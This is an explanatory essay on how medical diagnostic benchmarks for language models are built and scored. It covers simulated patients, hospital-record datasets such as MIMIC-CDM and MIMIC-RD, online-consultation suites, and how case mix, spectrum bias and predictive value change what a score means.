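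The scores also fell from round to round partly because the answer key became stricter. In the last round a model had to name the exact subtype, so "acute myeloid leukemia" earned only partial credit where the key gave the genetic group and risk class. Plainly wrong diagnoses fell from 17 percent in the first round to 12 percent in the last. Twenty very difficult cases from a single specialty are also weak evidence of how a model would handle a confused woman in an emergency department.

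Models can fail an interview even after gathering enough information. *MedRoundsQA* analyzes 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 30 percent, the model never asked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive, such as whether a patient with suspected heart failure gets breathless lying down. In 40 percent, the model had enough information for a diagnosis but gave only general advice about further tests. Another 13 percent ended with a diagnosis that was too broad. GPT-5.6 also had trouble with both asking questions and giving answers in CLIMB's interviews.

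None of these results shows how well a person would do with the same simulated patient. *MentalHospital* (2026) makes that comparison in psychiatry, with 12 models, 8 experienced clinicians and 14 trainees. On five objective measures, the trainees scored an average of 27 points higher than the best specialized medical model, and the clinicians scored 37 points higher. The clinicians also got higher ratings for how professionally they interviewed, though the best models matched or beat them on expressed empathy and diagnostic rigor. At least in psychiatry, then, an impossibly hard simulator doesn't fully explain the models' low scores in simulated interviews.

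### Is the simulated patient too helpful?

Li and colleagues tested three versions of their simulated patient and checked how many of its statements agreed with the case record. With no special instructions, 56 percent agreed. Telling the program to stick to the record and otherwise decline to answer raised this to 63 percent. Making it pick its reply from a list of facts raised it to 89 percent, so they used the third version.

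This was sensible for a benchmark, because a simulated patient who made things up would penalize models at random. But it also means that the simulated patient has perfect recall, understands every question and answers in the words of a medical record. Mrs. Ames would be more likely to answer a question about her cough by saying that she takes "the little white one". SDBench's gatekeeper is similar to the simulated patient.

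Huang and colleagues tested how much model performance depends on the program that answers the model's questions, using logic puzzles and gene networks rather than patients. They compared a cooperative program that gives the most helpful answer, one that picks at random among the possible answers, and one that gives the least helpful true answer. Models did best with the cooperative program, but the main findings held with all three. This suggests that a benchmark with an overly helpful patient can still rank models sensibly, although its scores are too high.

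When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the simulated users got better and less varied results than the people did. Those results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would struggle with.

A benchmark could use deliberately unreliable patients and still be fair if each case file had one column for what is true and another for what the patient would say. For Mrs. Ames, the first column would include glipizide and the second would have "don't know". The neighbor and the pharmacist would have columns too. Every model would then face the same gaps and mistakes, and the benchmark could score whether each model looked for a second source. This would cover the two middle rows of the table at the start of this section, which can't be tested with a patient who gives an accurate history.

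### Knowing when there is enough to decide

Doctors rarely have all the facts, and waiting for them can harm a patient as much as deciding too early. So a model has to recognize whether the missing facts could change the conclusion.

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with clinical scoring systems, in which a doctor adds up points and acts if the total reaches a threshold. The CHADS₂ score, for example, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older count one point each, and an earlier stroke counts two. A total of two or more means high risk.

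Suppose Mrs. Ames also had atrial fibrillation, and nobody knew her usual blood pressure or whether she had ever had a stroke. Her age, diabetes and heart failure already give her 3 points, so she is at high risk whatever the missing answers are. A man of 60 with diabetes, no heart failure and the same two facts missing could have a total anywhere from 1 to 4, so we can't tell whether he is at high risk. In general, a case is decidable if the lowest possible total reaches the threshold or the highest possible total falls short of it.

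Watanabe and colleagues wrote 94 cases for 16 such scores. About 30 cases had complete information, about 30 had gaps that don't matter, and about 30 had gaps that do. The models could answer "met", "not met" or "unable to determine". The researchers tested each model only on the scores it could explain correctly. The last column shows the results when the prompt told the model to reason step by step and choose "unable to determine" if uncertain.

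| Model | Complete | Gaps, still decidable | Gaps, undecidable | Undecidable, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| o3-pro | 100% | 97% | 34% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 93% | 57% | 77% |

The models rarely made mistakes when the information was complete, but they often gave a definite answer when the information was insufficient to support one. Of the 125 errors the researchers examined, 102 came from filling in a missing fact with a plausible value. Combinations of model and prompt that more often withheld an answer when information was missing also tended to withhold one more often when there was enough information to decide.

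The models are often right to assume that a condition is absent if it isn't mentioned. If a doctor's letter doesn't mention a stroke, there usually wasn't one, and exam vignettes follow the same convention. But the models could have said that they couldn't tell, and in an emergency department, a stroke may go unmentioned only because nobody asked. These are also arithmetic problems with a known threshold, which diagnosis doesn't have.

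*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) comes closer to diagnosis. It tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra on 50 computer-generated patients from DDXPlus. The models saw 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of each patient's facts, without being told how much was missing. Each time, they could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or hand the case to a doctor. The three models didn't all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 cases (50 patients at four levels of information). Gemini gave a diagnosis 92 percent of the time once it had three-quarters of the facts, while Qwen still asked for another fact half the time when it had all of them.

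Qwen's questions may have been reasonable, since a doctor with the complete DDXPlus record might well want an X-ray or a blood test. Yang and Wu have no answer key for the right action, only for the diagnosis, so their results show how the models' behavior differs but not which model behaves best.

The study also tested Qwen's questions by comparing, in 105 situations, the fact it asked for with one drawn at random from those it hadn't seen. Qwen went on to a correct diagnosis 44 percent of the time with its own choice and 38 percent with the random one, a difference that could be due to chance. When Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it got 105 of the 200 right. When it could also ask or hand over, 43 of those 105 no longer ended in a correct diagnosis, and most of these losses were not offset by gains elsewhere.

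### When real people supply the history

Bean and colleagues' study is the best evidence on what happens when a person supplies the history. They assigned 1,298 adults to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

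| | Names a relevant condition | Chooses the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot were more likely than chatbot users to name a relevant condition (1.76 times the odds), and the two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of the conversations, compared with about 95 percent when they had the whole scenario. Missing facts explain some of that drop, and so do narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which don't invite a list of possibilities. Accuracy fell even more afterward, because many participants left the right condition out of their answer even though the chatbot had mentioned it. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only a third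 of the suggestions were right, so participants had to choose without knowing how.

Small differences in how people described their symptoms could also change the chatbot's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot sent one of them to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Scores on ordinary benchmarks did not predict these results. On 236 MedQA questions chosen to cover the same conditions, the models scored higher in every comparison than their users did at naming conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the scenario right.

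The participants were healthy people acting out a written scenario. Someone with a real headache may describe it better or be too frightened to describe it well. The three models date from 2024 and are several generations old. A current model might ask for the missing symptoms more reliably and recover some of the first loss. The second loss would remain unless the model made clear which of its suggestions the person should act on.

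## Do datasets from real patient records fill the gaps?

Hospital records come from people who were ill, unlike the healthy volunteers who acted out Bean and colleagues' scenarios. The records contain old diagnoses, abbreviations, contradictions and blanks. Benchmark builders have to extract questions and answers from notes that doctors wrote for patient care.

### Cutting a test out of a hospital file

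The main source is MIMIC-IV, a database of records from almost 300,000 patients who came to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019, with identifying details removed. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues used it to build MIMIC-CDM for *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024). The set has 2,400 people who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain and had one of four diseases: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas).

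Hager and colleagues began with the diagnosis codes in each file. They then read the discharge summary, the report doctors write when a patient leaves, and kept only patients whose first listed diagnosis was one of the four. They excluded anyone who had two of the four. They also excluded patients whose history already named the disease, since most of these had been diagnosed at another hospital, and patients without a recorded physical examination, laboratory tests or an abdominal scan.

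They then hid the diagnosis by keeping the "findings" section of each radiology report, cutting the radiologist's conclusion, and replacing any remaining mentions of the diagnosis with underscores.

Suppose someone built a pneumonia dataset by the same rules. Mrs. Ames would be excluded if her doctors had listed worsening heart failure first and pneumonia second. She would also be excluded if the dataset covered heart failure, regardless of which diagnosis came first, or if a smaller hospital had transferred her with a letter that mentioned pneumonia. Each rule prevents a real problem with scoring, but together they remove many of the patients for whom several diseases make the diagnosis difficult. If she were included, her diabetes would appear as background, much as it does in an exam question.

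### What the file leaves out and gives away

Doctors write discharge summaries knowing how the case ended, so a summary can reveal the diagnosis even after the diagnosis itself is removed. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance*, a small test of older chatbots, removed the final diagnosis from 15 hospital cases but acknowledged that the remaining details might still make it obvious. Radiology reports can also reveal a diagnosis without naming it. In MIMIC-CDM, 791 of the 957 radiology reports on appendicitis patients describe the appendix as dilated, enlarged or full of fluid.

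A patient's file also contains only the tests that somebody ordered, so Hager and colleagues had to refuse when a model asked for any others. They argue that the record must contain everything needed for the diagnosis, since the doctors reached it. That is reasonable, but refusing other tests favors models that reason as those doctors did. A refusal also hints that the doctors saw no need for the test. To avoid giving this hint, SDBench's gatekeeper invents results for tests missing from the case.

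Only admitted patients have a discharge summary of this kind, so the dataset excludes people sent home from the emergency department. Abdominal pain accounts for about 10 percent of emergency visits, according to Hager and colleagues, and many of those patients presumably go home the same day without a firm diagnosis.

The answer key is the doctors' diagnosis, which may be wrong. If Mrs. Ames's doctors had treated her for a urinary infection and she had recovered because the antibiotic also treated her pneumonia, her file would list a urinary infection, and a model that correctly answered "pneumonia" would be marked wrong. Diagnosis codes add further errors because they are too coarse for many rare diseases.

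De-identifying notes to meet privacy rules also removes facts, so the models in Hager and colleagues' study were not given patients' age, sex or race. A doctor who didn't know that Mrs. Ames was 82 would have lacked one of the best reasons to suspect pneumonia even without a fever.

### Four diseases, in 2024 and since

Hager and colleagues tested Meta's open model Llama 2 and models derived from it. They couldn't test GPT-4 because the database's terms at the time barred sending records to outside companies. On 80 patients, with all the information provided, four hospital doctors averaged about 89 percent, and the models scored 16 to 25 points lower.

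When the models had to request the examination, tests and scans themselves, they did worse still. The table covers the whole dataset.

| Model | Everything provided | Model requests the information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Both columns cover the same patients, so the drop of 11 to 13 points comes from the task, not the mix of cases.

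The models also often failed to tell whether a laboratory value was too low when given its normal range, a task that only requires comparing two numbers. Llama 2 Chat got 26.5 percent of the low results right. Presenting the same facts in a different order changed a model's accuracy on one disease by up to 18 points. Hager and colleagues concluded that the models available then were unfit to make clinical decisions on their own. The results supported this, but those models are now several generations old.

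Later systems have caught up with the doctors on this test. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DxEvolve, a program that lets a language model order tests, look up guidelines and reuse written lessons from earlier patients. With strong recent models, it scored 90.4 percent on the 80 patients, against 88.8 percent for the doctors, a difference of about one patient. DxEvolve's result is more impressive because it had to choose its own tests, while the doctors received everything at once.

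On the other hand, DxEvolve learned from other patients in MIMIC-CDM, all of whom had one of the same four diseases. That experience is unlikely to lead it to consider a different diagnosis, such as a kidney stone. The first 1,000 patients also raised accuracy by about 9 percent, while the next 1,000 raised it by less than 1 percent.

*Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names the four possible diseases in its instructions to the diagnosing model. Given that list and the full patient record, Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, scored 76.9 percent. After training on other patients from the dataset, it scored 94.2 percent. A high score is therefore weak evidence of general diagnostic ability, since a small model can reach one after training on records from the same hospital.

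The mix of the four diseases also affects the score. A model that answered "appendicitis" for every patient would score 40 percent on MIMIC-CDM, where 957 of 2,400 patients have it. *MedGuideX* (2026) uses a version with 250 patients per disease, on which the same model would score 25 percent. Neither mix matches an emergency department, where most abdominal pain has some other cause.

The choice of average can change a conclusion. Shen and colleagues report that ordering tests at random (84.8 percent) beat LA-CDM, an earlier system trained to choose its tests (81.3 percent). But 81.3 is the plain average of LA-CDM's scores on four diseases, while 84.8 matches an average that counts every patient equally. Weighted that way, LA-CDM scores about 84 percent, roughly the same as random ordering.

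### Rare diseases in ordinary notes

MIMIC-CDM covers common diseases. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for rare ones in the same database. Earlier benchmarks had used either tidy published cases or diagnosis codes. More than half of the entries in Orphanet, a catalog of rare diseases, have no directly equivalent code, so the team searched the patients' notes instead.

A language model flagged mentions of rare diseases for 223 of 1,000 sampled patients. Four medical students then checked each mention, and a patient was kept if at least three of them agreed. That left 145 patients, about one in seven of the sample, with 120 different rare diseases, nearly all of which appeared only once or twice. The true share of patients with a rare disease may be higher, since nobody checked the patients the model hadn't flagged.

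A program turned each discharge summary into a list of findings, on average 128 per patient. The tested models received the list and named the ten most likely rare diseases.

| Model | Correct disease first | Correct disease in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19% | 35% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 19% | 34% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 14% | 31% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 11% | 26% |
| Mixtral | 8% | 21% |

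The top-ten rates are about 35 percent lower than those in an earlier study that took its labels from diagnosis codes. Eiz AlDin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the number of findings, which is more than ten times the number in some older rare disease datasets. Many of a real patient's findings have nothing to do with the rare disease. If Mrs. Ames also had a rare disease, its signs would be mixed in with her swollen ankles, high blood sugar and confusion, and a bare list wouldn't show which were new.

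The models did better when a patient's findings overlapped more with the features Orphanet lists for the disease, and they tended to miss patients with more ambiguous findings. This is some evidence from real patients that atypical presentations are harder for models as well as for doctors.

But the low scores don't show what the best models can do. All five models are open, the strongest dates from 2024, and none was given the test results or scans. The benchmark may also be unfair, because a discharge summary can mention a rare disease that a patient has had for years, and the findings from a stay for a broken hip might not point to it.

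### Suites that test much more than diagnosis

The datasets discussed so far test diagnosis. Broader suites include many kinds of medical text tasks, and their overall scores mostly reflect skills other than diagnosis.

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines 59 datasets into 87 tasks in nine languages and tests 95 models on them. Sixty-eight tasks use hospital notes or case reports, and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. Only a small minority, including MIMIC-CDM, require the model to make a diagnosis. The rest include finding drug names in a note, removing patients' names, assigning codes and writing summaries.

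The best overall score was 55.5 out of 100, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, after it had seen five worked examples of each task. Without examples the best score was 44.8. Results varied widely by specialty. These are the highest scores by any model without examples:

| Specialty | Best score |
|---|---|
| Neurology | 76.0 |
| Gastroenterology | 65.8 |
| Lung medicine | 62.8 |
| Pediatrics | 50.4 |
| Critical care | 46.6 |
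| Oncology | 22.5 |

Each specialty has its own mix of tasks, so the threefold gap in scores doesn't mean that models know three times as much about strokes as about tumors. One of the cancer datasets, for example, requires models to assign codes to tumors in Spanish notes. The best score was 9.9 on coding tasks in general and 70.9 on classification tasks, which include diagnosis.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on questions from the US medical licensing exam but 44.2 on BRIDGE, a discrepancy Wu and colleagues call sobering. A 2025 review of 39 medical benchmarks also found that models score lower on tests of practice than on tests of knowledge. The gap is probably real, but these comparisons can't measure its size because the patients, the task and the scoring rule all differ between the tests.

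The scoring rule alone can lower scores considerably. For summaries, BRIDGE uses ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. "Confused on arrival, treated for pneumonia" and "admitted with delirium due to a chest infection" describe the same stay but have no words in common. A good summary could therefore score close to zero, whereas a correct letter on an exam question always earns full marks. This means that an average of 44 doesn't show that the model got 44 percent of the tasks right. Hager and colleagues' comparison, which tests the same patients with and without the information provided, is a better measure of the difficulty that clinical practice adds.

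MedHELM, another suite from 2025, organizes 121 medical tasks in a scheme that 29 clinicians checked. It gives a good overview of what doctors might want from a model, including diagnosis. Wu and colleagues note that MedHELM combines a limited amount of hospital data with questions from exams and medical literature, so its overall score doesn't measure performance on real records alone either.

### Questions that people post online

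*LiveMedBench* uses consultations from four online medical communities, two in English and two in Chinese, and adds new cases every week so that models can't have seen them all in training. Of its 2,756 cases, the most are in digestive and liver medicine (375), followed by urology (210). These consultations could cover patients missing from hospital records, since many people who post them never go to a hospital.

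A chain of language models turns each discussion into a test case. One model collects every clinical fact the patient gave anywhere in the discussion. If a doctor asked about medicines and the patient replied two days later, the medicines appear in the finished case as though the patient had mentioned them unprompted.

Another model lists the facts that a doctor would need in order to answer, and drops the case unless the patient supplied more than half. If Mrs. Ames's neighbor had written, "My neighbor is 82 and suddenly confused, what should I do?", the list might include when the confusion started, fever, medicines, known illnesses and weakness on one side. His message gives none of these, so the case would be dropped. This filter keeps cases with smaller gaps but removes the most incomplete histories, which chatbots surely receive often.

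A model's answer earns points for matching the advice of the doctor who replied online. Suppose the doctor told the neighbor to take the patient to an emergency department today (10 points), said that an infection was likely (6) and asked him to bring her tablets (4). A model that only sends her to the emergency department gets 10 of 20 points, or 50 percent. If it also recommends a sleeping pill, and the rubric deducts 10 points for that, it gets zero.

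GPT-5.2 scored highest of 38 models, at 39.2 percent. The score is the share of points earned for advice, and the benchmark does not score diagnosis separately. Nobody followed up on the patients, so if the online doctor guessed wrong, the answer key is wrong too. The automatic grading is also only moderately reliable. On 50 cases, its scores had a correlation of 0.54 with those of two physicians.

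Models did relatively well in digestive and emergency medicine and poorly in dentistry, pediatric surgery and allergy. Among each leading model's 100 worst answers, the most common fault was ignoring or failing to use details about the patient, such as another disease or an earlier treatment (35 to 48 percent). Gaps in medical knowledge accounted for at most 17 percent. A language model classified the errors, so these percentages are approximate. The pattern fits the results on multimorbidity, where models often have the facts about each disease but fail to combine them for one patient.

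### The same Boston hospital

MedGuideX, MIMIC-RD and the systems of Shen and Ren all use records from Beth Israel Deaconess. So do several of BRIDGE's tasks, and MTDiag's emergency patients also come from a Boston hospital. Good results on five of these benchmarks are therefore closer to five tests on one hospital's patients than to five independent confirmations.

Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) draw all the patients in their benchmark, PhysAssistBench, from MIMIC-IV, which they describe as data from a US academic hospital with a heavy focus on intensive care. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, they caution that the results may not carry over to health systems with different diseases or ways of writing notes.

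PhysAssistBench has 324 sessions, each with four linked requests from a doctor to a model. A quarter of the sessions concern diagnostic workup, and the others cover drug safety, response to treatment and discharge. Before building a session, Du and colleagues checked that the patient's record held enough evidence for it, so the test excludes the sparsest records.

GLM-5, an open Chinese model, had the highest average in English, at 69.4 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most likely to reach 60 percent on all four requests in a session, but it did so in only 23.5 percent of sessions. All 14 models scored much lower when they had to question the patient than when they only had to look things up in the record, by 26 points on average. The patient's answers were fixed in advance, so the gap can't be because some models met a more difficult patient, but requests that involve an interview may also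 be harder in other ways.

Ren and colleagues also ran DxEvolve on 293 patients from the Chinese PLA General Hospital. Its overall accuracy was about the same as in Boston, but it did worse on appendicitis and cholecystitis and better on pancreatitis, so a stable average can hide changes that matter to individual patients. DxEvolve also beat the simpler system on liver abscesses and urinary infections, which were missing from its earlier lessons. This suggests that it had learned more than four labels.

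| Benchmark | Material | How much is diagnosis | Best result above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CDM | 2,400 hospital patients | All, four diseases | 94.2%, after training on the same dataset |
| MIMIC-RD | 145 hospital patients | All, rare diseases only | 35% in the first ten |
| BRIDGE | 87 tasks on clinical text | A small minority | 55.5, average of mixed measures |
| LiveMedBench | 2,756 online consultations | No separate score | 39.2% of points for advice |
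| PhysAssistBench | 324 sessions with hospital records | A quarter | 69.4% of criteria, English |

### Patients who turn out not to have the disease

Every patient in MIMIC-CDM has one of the four diseases and every patient in MIMIC-RD has a rare one, so neither benchmark penalizes a false alarm in a patient who has nothing serious. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) shows how much that matters by testing models on children with and without appendicitis from two German hospitals. In Regensburg, 86 children had appendicitis and 116 didn't. The last column gives the score each model would have had on a benchmark that included only the 86.

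| Model | Appendicitis found | False alarms | Accuracy | Accuracy on the 86 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69 of 86 | 34 of 116 | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 of 86 | 47 of 116 | 66% | 76% |
| OASST-Pythia 12B | 85 of 86 | 113 of 116 | 44% | 99% |

OASST-Pythia, an old and small model, predicted appendicitis for almost every child. It was the worst of the three models by a wide margin, but it would rank first on a benchmark that included no healthy children.

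GPT-5.5 missed 17 cases, which is serious because appendicitis can kill. A hybrid system that combines a language model with a conventional machine-learning program missed only 2. In the external test in Düsseldorf, the hybrid had the highest accuracy of all the systems, at 80.7 percent. However, 230 of the 301 children there had appendicitis, so a program that always said yes would have scored 76.4 percent. The children were also a selected group. Appendicitis was present in 43 percent of them at one hospital and 76 percent at the other, so most must have come because somebody already suspected it.

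The study included no doctors for comparison. Microsoft did compare MAI-DxO with physicians on emergency cases from hospital records, and MAI-DxO did much better. But it worked from records written by other doctors, who had already selected what information to include.

A benchmark of unselected patients would include everyone who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain in a given month, even those who went home without a diagnosis. Researchers would have to contact them a few weeks later to find out whether the pain had gone away or turned out to have a different cause.

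## How should a diagnostic score be read?

Until there is a benchmark of unselected patients, each hospital has to work out what a published score means for its own patients, and much of that work is arithmetic.

### A score is a weighted average

Suppose a benchmark has two strata. Its simple cases have one condition, a typical presentation and a complete history, and its complex cases lack at least one of these. (Mrs. Ames, with her heart failure, her missing fever and her forgotten tablets, lacks all three.) A model's overall accuracy is then

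accuracy = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the model's accuracies on the simple and the complex cases, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the shares of each kind, which add up to 1. With more strata, the sum has more terms. The accuracies depend on the model, but the weights depend on whoever picked the cases.

This example compares two invented models, first on a benchmark where 90 percent of cases are simple and then in a clinic where 40 percent are.

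| Accuracy | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Complex cases | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Benchmark, 90% simple | 0.883 | 0.862 |
| Clinic, 40% simple | 0.698 | 0.772 |

On the benchmark, X scores 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.883, two points higher than Y. With the clinic's mix of cases, Y scores seven points higher than X. Their scores are equal when 79 percent of cases are simple, because X's 4-point lead on those cases then cancels out its 15-point deficit on the rest. Someone choosing between them needs to know only whether more than about a fifth of the clinic's patients are complex.

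Published averages, such as CLIMB's, depend on the mix of cases in the same way. Rankings can also differ between studies. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that one team found general-purpose models did better than specialized clinical tools on medical benchmarks. Another team used real questions from clinicians, with graders from the matching specialty, and found that a specialized tool did better. The two studies used different questions, graders and scoring, so the mix of cases is only one possible explanation.

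### Too few cases, or none

Reweighting works only if the accuracy in each stratum is reliable. Suppose the benchmark has 180 simple cases and 20 complex ones, and X solves 11 of the complex ones. X's accuracy on those is 0.55, with a 95 percent margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45/20), or about 0.22, so its true accuracy on such cases could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.77.

This hardly affects the benchmark score, because the complex cases count for only a tenth of it. X's 0.883 has a margin of error of about 4 points. When the score is weighted to match the clinic, the same 20 cases count for 60 percent, and the margin of error around X's 0.698 grows to about 13 points.

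Y's lead is also uncertain, since it solved 14 of the 20 complex cases and X solved 11. Even if Y solved every case that X did and three more, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the models were equally good and differed on three cases, all three would favor the same model one time in four. Reducing the margin of error on X's score for complex cases to 5 points would take about 380 such cases.

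If a benchmark has no cases from some group, no choice of weights can make up for it. Suppose a model scores 0.90 on a benchmark that leaves out a group making up 30 percent of a clinic's patients. The model's accuracy in the clinic could be anywhere from 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63, if it gets everyone in that group wrong, to 0.63 + 0.30 = 0.93, if it gets everyone right. Quoting 0.90 for the whole clinic assumes that the model does equally well on the missing group. Missing groups are common, given that the average benchmark in the MedCheck audit covered about a fifth of the categories.

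Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If tests on similar patients suggest an accuracy between 0.5 and 0.8 for the missing group, the overall accuracy lies between 0.78 and 0.87. But that range depends on a judgment about how similar the patients are, which should be clear to the reader.

The same reasoning applies to a comparison of two models. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives the formula for a benchmark that leaves out a share *W* of its population:

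overall difference = (1 − *W*) × difference on the included part + *W* × difference on the missing part

If a model leads another by 4 points on the 70 percent of patients that a benchmark includes, it falls behind overall once it trails by more than about 9 points on the other 30 percent. Anybody comparing two scores can calculate this threshold without new data and ask whether a gap that large is plausible.

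Li tested whether missing cases change rankings, using a benchmark in which programs predict links between entries in a dictionary database. The benchmark leaves out 71,094 relevant entries that are still in the database. Restoring them reversed the order of only one of 15 pairs of programs on one measure of accuracy, and that reversal disappeared on another measure. Missing cases therefore need not change most rankings, at least in that field, but nobody could tell which pair would switch places without testing the missing entries.

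### Spectrum bias

The formula also assumes that a model does as well on the clinic's complex patients as on the patients in the benchmark. This problem also arose with laboratory tests. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein discussed two tests in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that had raised hopes and then disappointed. One measured carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that many bowel cancers release into the blood. The other, the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, used a reaction in white blood cells as a sign of bacterial infection.

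Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that a study must include a broad range of people with and without the disease, or the test will look better than it is. For example, comparing patients with advanced cancer to healthy volunteers is too easy a trial for a blood protein test, because people with early cancer may have little of the protein and people with certain other diseases may have a lot. They also argued that the test should be interpreted independently of the true diagnosis. Benchmarks made from case reports and discharge summaries often break this rule, because the person who chose the facts already knew the diagnosis.

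Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Usher-Smith and colleagues explain that many diseases come in degrees, and that the people near the borderline are the ones a test gets wrong. Both measures therefore depend on how many borderline people are in the study. In the paper's simulations, both varied by about 30 percent as the disease became more or less common.

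In a hypothetical example, Dr. B wants a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10 percent of whom have one. In one report, researchers tried the test on 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 patients from an orthopedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97 percent. In another, they tried it on the general population and found a sensitivity of 72 percent and a specificity of 92 percent.

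| Per 1,000 of Dr. B's patients | Using the first report | Using the second report |
|---|---|---|
| Infected and test positive | 97 | 72 |
| Not infected and test positive | 27 | 72 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 78% | 50% |

Both columns already use the right share of infected patients. If Dr. B corrected the first report for how common infection is in his practice, much as a reader reweights a benchmark, he would still be too optimistic, because people with broken bones are too easy to tell apart from people with infected throats.

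So a stratum label like "pneumonia" or "complex" isn't enough to interpret a language model's score. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* explains that sensitivity changes with the severity of the disease, and specificity with the other conditions found in people who don't have it. A model that can tell pneumonia from tension headache may fail to tell it from heart failure, which can also cause breathlessness and crackles in the lungs. A benchmark could include hundreds of pneumonia cases and still overstate how well a model recognizes the disease in women like Mrs. Ames.

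Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term "spectrum effect" because a test really performs differently in different groups. Elie and Coste (2008) use both terms in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reserving "bias" for differences large enough to change how likely a patient is to have the disease after a given result.

### Benchmarks without healthy patients

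A doctor reading a model's answer mostly wants to know how likely it is to be right. For a positive diagnosis, this is the positive predictive value, the share of people flagged who have the disease. It depends heavily on how common the disease is. If a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, its positive predictive value is 90% when half the patients have the disease, but about 8% when 1% do.

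| Per 1,000 patients | Half have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 500 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 450 | 9 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The model is right about 90 percent of the patients in both columns, but in the second column eleven of every twelve alarms are false. For half of its alarms there to be correct, the model could wrongly flag only 9 of the 990 people without the disease, a specificity of about 99 percent.

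As the appendicitis comparison showed, a benchmark without healthy patients doesn't show how often a model raises false alarms. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure this for MAI-DxO. A model with a sensitivity of 0.9 for a disease that 1 percent of people have could have a positive predictive value anywhere from just under 1 percent to 100 percent, depending on its false alarm rate.

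Adding healthy patients to a benchmark helps, but the builder still decides how many to add. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching text, warns that a study which recruits sick and healthy people separately can't show how likely a flagged person is to be sick, and that this probability has to come from the clinic. Such studies also tend to pick people who are clearly sick or clearly healthy, as with Dr. B's orthopedic patients.

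### Does a higher exam score mean a better diagnostician?

All of this assumes that the cases test diagnosis, but most medical models are judged on exams. Alaa and colleagues found that 60 percent of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models used benchmarks built from medical exams. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, the computer scientist Deborah Raji says that exam benchmarks were the basis for much of the optimism about these systems.

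Alaa and colleagues tested whether MedQA is suited to this role. They took questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each one, they retrieved 10 doctors' notes from a large academic hospital that named the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan section. They then compared the models' accuracy on the questions with their accuracy on the matching notes.

| Model | MedQA | Notes | Notes, after a right MedQA answer | Notes, after a wrong MedQA answer |
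|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

(The last column follows from the other three if every question carries equal weight. Alaa and colleagues don't report it.)

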